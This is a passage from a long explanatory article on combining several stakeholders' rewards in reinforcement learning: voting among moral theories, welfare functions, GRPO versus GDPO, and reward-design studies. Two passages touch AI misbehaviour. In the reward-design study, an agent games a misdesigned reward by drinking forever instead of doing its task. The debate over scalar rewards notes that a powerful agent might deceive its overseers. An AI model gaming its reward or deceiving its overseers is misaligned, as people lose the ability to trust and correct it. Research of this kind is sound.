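Qₖ(s, a) is the expected return for objective k after action a in state s. For each objective, the algorithm proposes a policy and sets ηₖ so that the proposal's average KL divergence from the old policy stays within a limit εₖ. Doubling the rewards doubles both Qₖ and ηₖ, so the proposal stays the same. The algorithm then trains one new policy to fit all the proposals together. A larger εₖ gives an objective more influence, and an objective with a limit of 0 has none. Someone still has to choose these limits, but they don't need to know the scale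 of the rewards.

### Voting with a budget

Ecoffet and Lehman designed their voting systems for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has a *credence*, the designer's degree of belief in it. Under *Nash voting*, each theory has a budget of votes for the episode. A neural network votes for or against every available action on the theory's behalf, and its votes are deducted from the budget. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. The networks are trained against each other, each to get the best outcome by its own theory's standards.

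The tests use grid-world versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track where it will hit one. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −X. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0. The utilitarian preference for diverting should therefore carry more weight as X rises. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won, whatever the value of X, because there was only one decision to make and both networks used their whole voting budget on it. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two dilemmas in each episode, without giving the networks X for the second one in advance, the networks sometimes saved votes in a low-stakes first dilemma.

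Nash voting also failed to produce a compromise. In another version, the agent can divert the trolley towards two people or push a large man onto the track to stop it.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly as good as pushing by utilitarian standards, and it avoids the worst outcome under the deontological theory. Yet apart from minor artefacts, the agent never diverted it, and instead took the action ranked highest by whichever theory had the higher credence. The agent did compromise when the networks trained without information about which theory they were competing against, so tactical voting seems to explain part of the failure.

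Choosing one theory at random and following it has the same weakness. If two theories score three actions at (0, 100), (99, 99) and (100, 0), this random dictator rule never picks the middle one. Repeated draws are also dangerous, because a theory with a credence of 0.1% that favours a catastrophic action would eventually be chosen.

### Variance voting

*Variance voting* removes the tactics by calculating each theory's votes directly from its expected returns. In state s, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

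Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here Cᵢ is the credence of theory i, Qᵢ(s, a) is its expected return after action a in state s, and μᵢ(s) is the average of Qᵢ over the available actions. The variance σᵢ² measures how much Qᵢ differs between actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when Qᵢ is the same for every action in each of those states.

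This system did compromise. With X = 10 and equal credences, diverting scores highest in a single-choice version of the dilemma because it is above average under both theories. The system also responded to the number of people at risk, because the formula averages the variance over many states. In a simplified version of the original dilemma, each episode has one two-way choice and X is spread evenly from 1 to 10. The utilitarian preference for diverting is X − 1 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, while the deontological preference for doing nothing is 1 point, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when (X − 1)/2.6 is greater than 2, which means X is above about 6.2. If the formula calculated the variance separately for each dilemma, the two theories would have equal influence at every X.

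Variance voting estimates each theory's expected returns under the policy the agent will actually follow. Q-learning, a standard learning method, would instead calculate them as if each theory got its way at every later step. Ecoffet and Lehman tested Q-learning in a dilemma where the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. The utilitarian theory voted too strongly for the lie because its estimated returns included the benefit of the push. It was often outvoted at the next step, so the agent lied without saving anyone. Variance voting avoids this problem but can still fail to settle, because the variances depend on which states the agent visits, which in turn depend on the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which the agent switches back and forth forever, although their trolley tests showed only some mild instability.

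The formulas would work equally well with drivers and pedestrians in place of moral theories, using each group's share of the population, for example, as its credence. The justification would differ, because a person who is unsure which theory is right gives several of them influence in case the favourite is wrong, whereas both groups at the crossing are certainly affected. Ignoring the size of the stakes is also harder to defend between groups than between theories, since most people think they can at least roughly compare people's gains and losses, while moral theories may have no common unit even in principle. A program can calculate what a theory recommends, but it has to infer people's preferences from their behaviour or reports, which they may distort.

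### Ranking a policy against all the others

Alamdari and colleagues replace scores with ranks. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. Together, these points form a geometric shape. A policy's rank for a stakeholder is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that the stakeholder likes less. Rescaling a stakeholder's scores therefore doesn't change the rank.

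For the crossing, imagine a triangle with one of the three policies at each corner and every lottery between them inside or along the edges. Drivers prefer the balanced policy to half of the triangle, and pedestrians prefer it to three-sevenths. Different voting rules can then use these ranks:

- *Borda count* picks the policy with the highest total rank. At the crossing, it is a lottery that uses cars-first about 53% of the time and walkers-first otherwise.
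- *Approval voting* sets a threshold, such as 90%, and picks a policy that as many stakeholders as possible rank above it.
- The *max-quantile rule* makes the lowest rank as high as possible. At the crossing, it uses cars-first about 52% of the time, and each group prefers the result to about 53% of all the lotteries.

There is always some policy that every stakeholder prefers to at least 1/e of all policies, or about 37%, however many stakeholders there are. The proof uses the policy at the shape's centre of mass. A stakeholder's return is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies they like less than the central one lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre. Branko Grünbaum proved that such a cut leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The central policy doesn't depend on what the stakeholders want, and the max-quantile rule can often do much better.

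Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a problem in which an inspector watches five warehouses but can visit only one at a time. A warehouse left alone can become risky and then have an incident. In one version, each of five stakeholders cares about a different warehouse, and in the other, each of ten cares about a random selection of warehouses. The table gives averages over ten generated cases. The Gini index measures inequality, so lower is better. Higher is better for Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean of the stakeholders' returns.

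| Rule | Gini, five stakeholders | Nash welfare, five | Gini, ten stakeholders | Nash welfare, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

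The rank-based rules gave much more equal results, especially with five stakeholders, where the policy with the highest total return almost ignored one of them. But the design of the experiment favours these rules. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each stakeholder's penalties by a random number between 0.25 and the number of stakeholders, so one person's penalties could be up to 40 times another's in the larger version. The top two rules in the table used these unequal numbers directly. The researchers then rescaled every stakeholder's return to run from 0 to 1 before calculating inequality and welfare. This is a fair test if the multipliers are arbitrary units, but if they stand for real differences in harm, the rescaling removes the reason for protecting some people more than others. The comparison also leaves out the sum of rescaled returns, so it can't show whether ranks work better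 than simple rescaling.

Calculating the ranks takes a lot of computation. The researchers sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate them in a problem with 243 states. They expect that scaling beyond thousands of stakeholders, states or actions will require better algorithms. Researchers are also applying voting rules to other kinds of training. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design training objectives for reward models that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose the rule deliberately.

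### Who counts as one group

When each group has an equal say, the result depends on how people are divided into groups. If the town lists car drivers and van drivers separately, and both have the same returns as before, the rescaled sum for cars-first rises to 2, compared with 1.43 for balanced and 1 for walkers-first. Splitting the drivers into two groups breaks the tie, even though nobody's interests have changed.

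Ecoffet and Lehman found a less obvious version of this problem, in which a theory gains influence by splitting into variants. In their example, a theory with a credence of 40% gets a budget of 0.4, its rival gets 0.6, and the strength of a vote is the square root of the budget used on it. The rival wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the first theory splits into two variants that agree about the decision, each with a budget of 0.2, their combined vote is 0.89 and they win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and then multiplying its votes by its credence. The equivalent for groups of people is to multiply each group's votes by its number of members, which gives an equal say to people rather than groups.

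An example from Peitler and Schlag shows that the number of people in each group can change which option has the higher total benefit. A monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35. If a regulator required a single price, it would be $30. Adults would gain more money than students would lose, so the single price has the higher total in dollars. But if each person's benefit is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, each student would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06 and each adult would rise from 0.25 to about 0.33. On this measure, separate prices have the higher total when there are equal numbers of students and adults, while the single price has the higher total when students make up less than about 29% of customers.

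### Options that nobody would choose

The results of equal-say methods also depend on which policies are possible, including ones that nobody would use. Suppose the traffic lights have a fault mode worth 2 to drivers and −5 to pedestrians. It is no better than any of the three policies for drivers and much worse for pedestrians. Including it widens the range of pedestrian scores, so the differences between the realistic policies become a smaller share of that range. The rescaled sums become 1.5 for cars-first, 1.21 for balanced and 1 for walkers-first, which breaks the tie in favour of drivers.

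Ecoffet and Lehman saw the same effect when they added a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem, which the utilitarian theory scored at −300 and the deontological one at −10. The agent never took this action, but adding it changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. With X = 10, the utilitarian preference for diverting shrinks to 0.06 standard deviations, while the deontological preference for doing nothing is 0.22. The added action did not affect Nash voting. Deleting any option that every theory ranks below another would fix this case, but the problem would return if a theory with even a tiny credence favoured doomsday.

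Ranking by volume has the same weakness. With the fault mode included, the Borda lottery at the crossing uses cars-first about 60% of the time instead of 53%, and the max-quantile lottery uses it about 57% instead of 52%.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, since Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any method with all the properties one would want. Peitler and Schlag also argue that the available options can be relevant. They cite Sen's example of a polite guest who would take an apple from a bowl of two but not from a bowl of one. The example is a reason to consider the options people have, but a weaker reason to give pedestrians less influence because their traffic lights can break down.

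Rescaling over everything that could conceivably happen is one way to prevent small changes in the list of options from altering the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens's earlier defence of relative utilitarianism assumes a set of options wide enough to include each person's best and worst outcomes. Someone then has to decide what is conceivable, and that decision affects everyone's influence.

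### When one group has more at stake

The pedestrians' returns would double if they were recorded in half-points. They would also double if a new school beside the crossing made everything about the lights matter twice as much to pedestrians. A rule based only on the returns can't distinguish these cases, so if it gives the same result after the change of units, it must also give the same result after the change in stakes.

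Rescaling can give a lot of influence to a group that is barely affected. If the lights make a difference of only 0.01 points to a third group, rescaling stretches that difference to run from 0 to 1, and the group has as much influence as the pedestrians. If the lights made no difference to the group, it would have no influence, so a tiny change in what is at stake for a group can be enough to give it equal influence.

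Peitler and Schlag discuss a starker case from Pearce. A planner chooses between two options for five children. Under the first, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the planner rescales over these two options alone, the first wins by 4 to 1. If the planner also considers outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one toy is a tiny part of any child's range and death is most of it, so the second option wins.

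Using a wider range of outcomes helps here because the worst outcome is similar for all the children. It helps less when people's worst outcomes differ in severity. If one stakeholder's worst outcome is death and another's is a small financial loss, both outcomes score 0. The method assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to everyone, which is the kind of comparison between people it was supposed to avoid.

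Defenders can reply that a group with a fixed amount of influence can use it where it cares most. Shelton's sources save their votes for the junction, and variance voting gives a theory more influence in decisions where it has more at stake than usual. This works well when groups have similar stakes overall but care about different decisions. However, because it compares each group only with itself, a group for whom every decision is serious gets no more total influence than one for whom every decision is trivial.

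A designer could also adjust each group's share when the stakes are clearly unequal, using outside evidence such as injury rates, though this brings back rough comparisons between groups. *Accounting for Context* (2026) studies a similar adjustment, in which agents change their credences in moral theories to suit the situation. It proves that if the situation can change the credences freely, some methods will rank an action above another that every theory prefers. Ecoffet and Lehman, following the philosopher William MacAskill, suggest using comparisons where they exist, by adding up the scores of theories that share a unit and then voting only between the combined theories that remain. A town could add up minutes of delay for drivers and bus passengers, then give the total one vote against pedestrians' risk of injury.

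## How reward weights turn into behaviour

Suppose the town agrees on how to count the two groups. It gives drivers' rewards a weight of w and pedestrians' rewards the remaining 1 − w, and the controller learns whichever policy has the highest weighted sum. Someone might expect a weight of 0.4 to give drivers about 40% of what they could get. At the crossing, it gives them their lowest return. The three policies score as follows:

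- Walkers-first: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w
- Balanced: 6w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + w
- Cars-first: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

| Drivers' weight | Walkers-first | Balanced | Cars-first | Policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 2 | Walkers-first |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 | Walkers-first |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 | Walkers-first |
| 7/15 | 5.73 | 5.47 | 5.73 | Tie between the extremes |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 | Cars-first |
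| 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 8.4 | Cars-first |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 | Cars-first |

The controller learns the walkers-first policy until the drivers' weight, w, reaches 7/15 (about 0.467), and the cars-first policy after that. Doubling w from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore changes no one's return, while raising it from 0.46 to 0.47 takes drivers from their lowest return to their highest. Near the switch, the two policies have almost equal scores, so small errors in the controller's estimates could lead two training runs with the same weight to opposite policies.

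The balanced policy is not optimal at any weight, because it beats cars-first only when w is below 3/7 and beats walkers-first only when w is above 1/2. An engineer who tried every weight would see only cars-first and walkers-first, and might conclude that no compromise exists.

Weights set how much of one stakeholder's reward the controller will give up for another's, so their effect depends on which trade-offs are possible in the environment. Moving from walkers-first to cars-first gives drivers 8 more points and pedestrians 7 fewer, so the controller switches once 8w exceeds 7(1 − w). Hayes and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants to double a power plant's average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this, because outcomes need not change in proportion to the weights.

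Behaviour can also change smoothly as the weights change. Suppose the traffic lights could divide green time in any proportion, and the best achievable pairs of returns formed a quarter circle of radius 10. The drivers' return would then be about 3.2 at a weight of 0.25, 7.1 at 0.5 and 9.5 at 0.75. The return rises with the weight, but not in proportion to it.

### Policies that no weight can select

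A graph shows the difference between these two cases. Each policy is a point, with the drivers' return on the horizontal axis and the pedestrians' return on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and changing the weights changes the line's slope. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it slides outwards. At the crossing, a line between cars-first and walkers-first passes through (6, 5.5), which is 0.5 above balanced. Whatever the weights, the sliding line therefore passes balanced before it reaches at least one of the other two policies.

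The *convex hull* of the points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Weighted sums can select only policies on its outer edge. No set of weights selects a policy if some lottery between the others is better for everyone, provided no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Such a lottery has a higher weighted sum than the policy. Since the lottery's sum is the average of the sums of the policies in it, at least one of those policies must also score higher, and the agent will prefer that one. Conversely, if no lottery is better for everyone, a standard theorem about convex shapes shows that some weights put the policy first or tie it for first.

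The dent at the crossing is shallow. If balanced gave pedestrians 6 points instead of 5, balanced would win at any weight between 3/7 and 1/2. That range is still so narrow that an engineer testing weights in steps of 0.1 would find balanced only at 0.5, where it ties with cars-first.

If the town accepts lotteries and judges policies by their average returns, it loses nothing by missing balanced, because some lotteries between the two extremes give both groups a higher average return. Hayes and colleagues explain that, for any policy, some lottery over the policies that weights can select gives every group at least as high an average return. The town still has to choose the odds of the lottery separately, because the weights don't determine them. At a weight of exactly 7/15, every lottery between the two extremes has the same score, and at any other weight one of the extremes scores highest.

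Lotteries don't help if every hour has to be acceptable by itself. In that case, a designer who wants balance needs a different objective, such as a welfare function that favours the worse-off group.

### Size, frequency and timing

Doubling the size of a reward has the same effect as doubling its weight. Other design choices also change how much a reward counts, though engineers may not think of them as weights.

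A reward's effect on behaviour depends partly on how often it occurs. Suppose a traffic-light controller loses 1 point for every second a pedestrian waits and gains 50 each time it clears a queue of cars. If a pedestrian waits a minute, the controller loses 60 points, which is more than it gains by clearing a queue. If an engineer later has the controller act every half-second but leaves the penalty at 1 point per step, it loses 120 points for the same wait, so the change doubles the effective weight on pedestrians' waiting time.

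Discounting reduces a group's influence when its rewards arrive later than another's. Suppose drivers' points arrive immediately, pedestrians' points arrive 20 steps later, and γ is 0.95. Pedestrians' points then count for only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of their stated value. The drivers' weight at which the policy switches to cars-first, their favourite, falls from 0.467 to about 0.24.

Rewards that vary a lot can also make changes in other rewards harder to detect during training. Suppose heavy traffic on some days gives the drivers' hourly return a standard deviation of 50, while the pedestrians' return has a standard deviation of 1. If the agent receives only the total, it needs about 2,500 times as many episodes to detect a one-point gain for pedestrians as it would if it received their return alone. The weights still determine which policy is best in the long run, but training may end before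 the agent has learned which actions help pedestrians.

### Normalising rewards before or after adding them

Developers of language models face the same problems when they train one model on several rewards, such as correctness, length and formatting. Many use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and gives each a total reward. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer.

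*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding rewards before normalising them can discard information. For example, two answers might be scored on two yes-or-no rewards worth 1 point each. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the second answer earns both rewards, so training pushes no harder towards an answer that satisfies both aims. GDPO instead normalises each reward separately, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole training batch. Before that rescaling, the answer that earns both rewards has an advantage of 1.41.

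GDPO does not always distinguish between answers that earn different rewards. Liu and colleagues state that if three answers each earn exactly one of two rewards, but not all the same one, they would get non-zero advantages. But with equal weights, the two normalised rewards in their formula cancel exactly, so all three advantages are zero.

The order of these steps also changes what a weight means. When developers add first, GRPO divides the whole total by one number, which leaves the exchange rate between the rewards unchanged. When they normalise first, each weight is in effect divided by the standard deviation σₖ of its own reward within the group:

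effective weight of reward k = wₖ / σₖ

Suppose eight of sixteen answers are correct but only one is short enough. The standard deviations are about 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so equal weights count length about twice as much as correctness for that question. If all sixteen answers are short enough, the length reward has no effect, however large its weight. With stakeholders, this rescales each group's rewards for every batch of samples, so a group's influence depends partly on how much its rewards happen to vary across the sampled behaviours.

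To test whether reward weights control behaviour, Liu and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within the limit. The models first learned to write short answers. With the smallest model, both training methods tested reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness fell.

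The researchers then kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for a 7-billion-parameter model. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. As at the crossing, a large change in the weight had very little effect until the weight passed some point, but Liu and colleagues attribute their result to short answers being easier to learn than correct ones.

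Giving the model the length reward only when its answer was also correct worked better than changing the reward's weight. The table shows the results on AIME for the same model, with both weights at 1.

| Training method | When the model earned the length reward | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | Any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
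| GRPO | Short and correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Short and correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under the stricter rule, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the number of over-long answers, as a developer would expect. The rule strongly prioritises correctness, since it gives no reward for brevity when an answer is wrong. That may make sense for maths, but a rule that rewarded the controller for helping pedestrians only after it had satisfied drivers would be much harder to defend.

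GDPO usually beat GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but not as consistently as they claim. Without the stricter rule, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all fifteen combinations of model and maths test. It was more accurate than GRPO in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. When the researchers trained a model to write code with two rewards, GDPO led to a higher pass rate on all four sets of coding problems, but to slightly more over-long answers on two of them. They also trained small models to call software tools. Averaged over five runs, the smallest model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the model's accuracy was 29.3% and it never learned the format.

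Other developers have since used the method to improve prompts for image generation (*APE*, 2026) and to train a model that searches for information (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026). That they use it is not independent evidence that it works better than GRPO, and the comparisons above come from the team that invented it.

### Weights that engineers chose by hand

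Before these methods appeared, two studies examined rewards written by experts. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars. The stakeholders include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents and regulators. A faster trip mainly benefits the passengers, but a crash can injure people outside the car, so the size of the crash penalty partly determines how much risk other people bear for the passengers' convenience.

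Knox and colleagues had enough detail on nine of the reward functions to compare the returns for a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to the car that crashes.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. An invented reward function shows how this works. The car earns 100 points for a complete trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and loses P points if it crashes. Staying parked earns 0, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − P. If a share p of trips succeed, driving and parking have the same expected return when

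100p + (1 − p)(50 − P) = 0, so p/(1 − p) = (P − 50)/100.

The left side of the second equation is the number of successful trips per crash. Adding the half-trip before the crash gives a total distance of P/100 trips per crash. If each trip is 10 km and the penalty is 200, twice the reward of 100, the car still earns more by driving than by parking unless it crashes more than once every 20 km. Requiring a million kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of 10 million points. With a penalty below 50, the car earns more by driving than by staying parked even if it is certain to crash, and the seven reward functions have this flaw.

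None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest favoured driving over parking when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated such drivers do. Their estimate is rough, and one of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the gap is far too large for those caveats to explain.

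Engineers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. An agent that drives badly at first will crash often, and with a large penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. Engineers can also limit the crash rate and let the training algorithm adjust the penalty. Researchers described how they chose eight of the reward functions, and in each case they had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably.

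Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its goal is to avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

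Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards failed in at least one layout of the grid, meaning the agent would earn the most by doing something other than the task. The main cause was that participants rated how good each situation was and entered the ratings as rewards, without considering how long the agent would spend in each. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. The agent earns the most under these rewards by standing at the water and drinking forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

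A rough calculation for a layout with the food nine steps from the water shows why. The agent becomes thirsty on about one step in ten, so it can eat for about ten steps, which earns 10 points. It then walks back hungry and thirsty for nine steps, which loses 9, and returns to the food hungry for nine steps, which earns 2.7. The total is 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, compared with up to 0.3 for drinking. Even this overestimates the return from eating, because it ignores the chance of getting thirsty again on the way to the food. A traffic engineer who set weights by judging how bad a pedestrian's wait is compared with a driver's could make the same mistake by ignoring how long each wait lasts.

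Trial and error also produced rewards that suited one training set-up and failed in others. Booth and colleagues examined 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layout. Fifteen of them had earlier abandoned a reward function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion was fairly easy to meet, since a much better result under a single algorithm was enough.

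Their computer experiments give stronger evidence. The team ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did the task when trained on them, first with γ = 0.99 and then with γ = 0.8. The correlation between the rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With one reward function, agents spent between 5,000 and 20,000 training steps without hunger at γ = 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8. Both studies cover a single kind of task, but they suggest that engineers can't safely carry weights from one training set-up to another. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, list discounting as a separate source of misalignment.

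Later researchers have looked for ways to check rewards more directly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little attention to reward design in self-driving research, and pointed out that the right trade-off depends on the region, the weather and the type of road. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a stakeholder's. The measure can mislead if the stakeholder's stated preferences are inaccurate. A designer with several stakeholders could use it to see whose preferences a set of weights reflects, but would still have to decide which stakeholders to favour.

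*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) sets its reward weights to fit the ranking of answers its researchers want. Their search agent earns between 0 and 1 for its answer, plus a bonus for finding useful information along the way. They capped the bonus at 0.25 so that a fully correct answer always ranks above a completely wrong one. Before training with the bonus, they also tried several weights on thousands of saved runs to see how often each would reverse the order of two answers. They did not use test scores to choose between the weights.

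A bonus with a small cap can still have a large effect on training. If every answer in a group earns the same score before the bonus, their rewards differ only by the bonus. An algorithm that divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, then cancels the bonus's weight, so a bonus capped at 0.01 would have the same effect on training as one capped at 0.25.

### Whether one reward number is enough

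These difficulties are part of a wider dispute about whether designers should use a single reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argues that maximizing one reward could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that only seeks to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go, was rewarded only at the end of each game, for winning or losing, yet it discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. The paper also argues that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

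In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward may be sufficient for learning and imitation, but not for balancing conflicting aims. They object that a weighted sum can't select policies in concave parts of the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one aim without doing worse on another. Some rankings also can't be expressed as a single number, such as a strict order of priority in which even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed. With a finite number of policies, a large enough weight on safety gives the same order, but this can fail when returns vary continuously.

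The objection about dents applies to weighted sums, but not to every reward that is a single number. The town could give the controller a reward once an hour, equal to the lower of the two groups' totals for that hour. Balanced would score 5 and each of the others 2, so the controller would learn balanced. However, it would have to keep track of both totals during the hour and would get no feedback until the end.

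Vamplew and colleagues' stronger argument is that an agent trained only on the combined reward can't tell what it would have received under different priorities, so changing the weights later requires more training. An agent that learns about each reward separately can prepare policies for many possible weights and switch between them. Separate rewards also make decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a robot why it broke a vase. A robot with one combined reward could report only that avoiding the vase would have lowered its score by 3.451, while one with separate rewards could report that it would have raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the robot misjudged that risk or gave it too much weight.

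The two sides also disagree about safety. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues see this as dangerous because an agent that powerful would have no reason to protect anything except its supply of pebbles. They propose separate rewards for safety and ethics, with people reviewing the trade-offs and adjusting them as problems appear. This gives people more chances to notice a bad trade-off, but it only covers harms that someone has included in the reward vector. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that an agent more intelligent than its overseers might deceive them, so the approach would not guarantee control.

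## Rules that look at how benefits are distributed

Balanced is the only one of the three policies at the crossing that gives both groups at least 5 points, but no set of weights makes it the best policy. A welfare function can select it, because it can make a point worth more when it goes to a group that has few points. The designer then has to decide how strongly to favour the group with the fewest.

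### Four formulas and a family

Let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ be the stakeholders' returns under a policy. Researchers mostly combine them in one of four ways:

- The *sum*, v₁ + … + vₙ, treats a gain of a given size as equally valuable whoever receives it.
- The *minimum*, min(v₁, …, vₙ), judges a policy by the stakeholder who does worst under it. It follows the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequality is acceptable only if it benefits the people who have least.
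- *Nash welfare*, (v₁ × … × vₙ)^(1/n), is the geometric mean of the returns. It compares proportional changes, so doubling one stakeholder's return makes up for halving another's. The name comes from the mathematician John Nash, who used the product in his theory of bargaining.
- *Generalised Gini welfare*, w₁v₍₁₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, first sorts the returns so that v₍₁₎ is the lowest and v₍ₙ₎ the highest. The weights shrink from w₁ to wₙ, so the worst-off stakeholder counts most, but the others still count.

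The Gini weights depend on how the groups' returns rank, so if the pedestrians' return rises above the drivers', the two groups swap weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* explains that economists devised the formula to measure income inequality, and that it reduces to the minimum when all the weight is on the lowest return. The table uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

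| Rule | Cars-first | Walkers-first | Balanced | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 11 | Cars-first |
| Minimum | 2 | 2 | 5 | Balanced |
| Nash welfare | 4.47 | 4.24 | 5.48 | Balanced |
| Generalised Gini | 4.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 | Balanced |

The Gini rule picks the balanced option only if the worse-off group's weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57. At 0.55, the worse-off group still gets extra weight, but the rule picks the cars-first option.

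*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* requires a fair formula to have three properties. The score should rise when a gain hurts nobody (efficiency), stay the same when the stakeholders are swapped (impartiality), and rise when the distribution becomes more equal (equity). Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the third property through the *Pigou–Dalton principle*. Under this principle, the score should rise when some return moves from a better-off stakeholder to a worse-off one without reversing who is ahead. Changing (10, 2) to (9, 3) raises the product from 20 to 27 and the minimum from 2 to 3, but the sum fails the principle because it stays at 12. The minimum can also fail, because with three stakeholders a transfer from the richest to the middle one leaves it unchanged.

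The *p-mean* joins the first three formulas into one family. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define it for positive returns as

M_p(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As p falls to 0 it becomes Nash welfare, and as p falls towards −∞ it approaches the minimum. Lower values of p favour the worse-off more strongly. At the crossing, the balanced policy scores highest when p is below about 0.66, and the cars-first policy scores highest when p is above that. *FairDICE* (2025) uses the same family under the name *alpha-fairness*, where alpha equals 1 − p.

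### Choosing the zero

The minimum rule still depends on the units used for each group's scores, and Nash welfare depends on where zero is set. Multiplying the pedestrians' scores by four changes the minimum rule's choice to cars-first, the policy pedestrians like least, because they no longer look like the worse-off group. Nash welfare still selects the balanced policy, but adding ten points to every pedestrian score changes its choice to cars-first, because the pedestrians' losses then look proportionally smaller.

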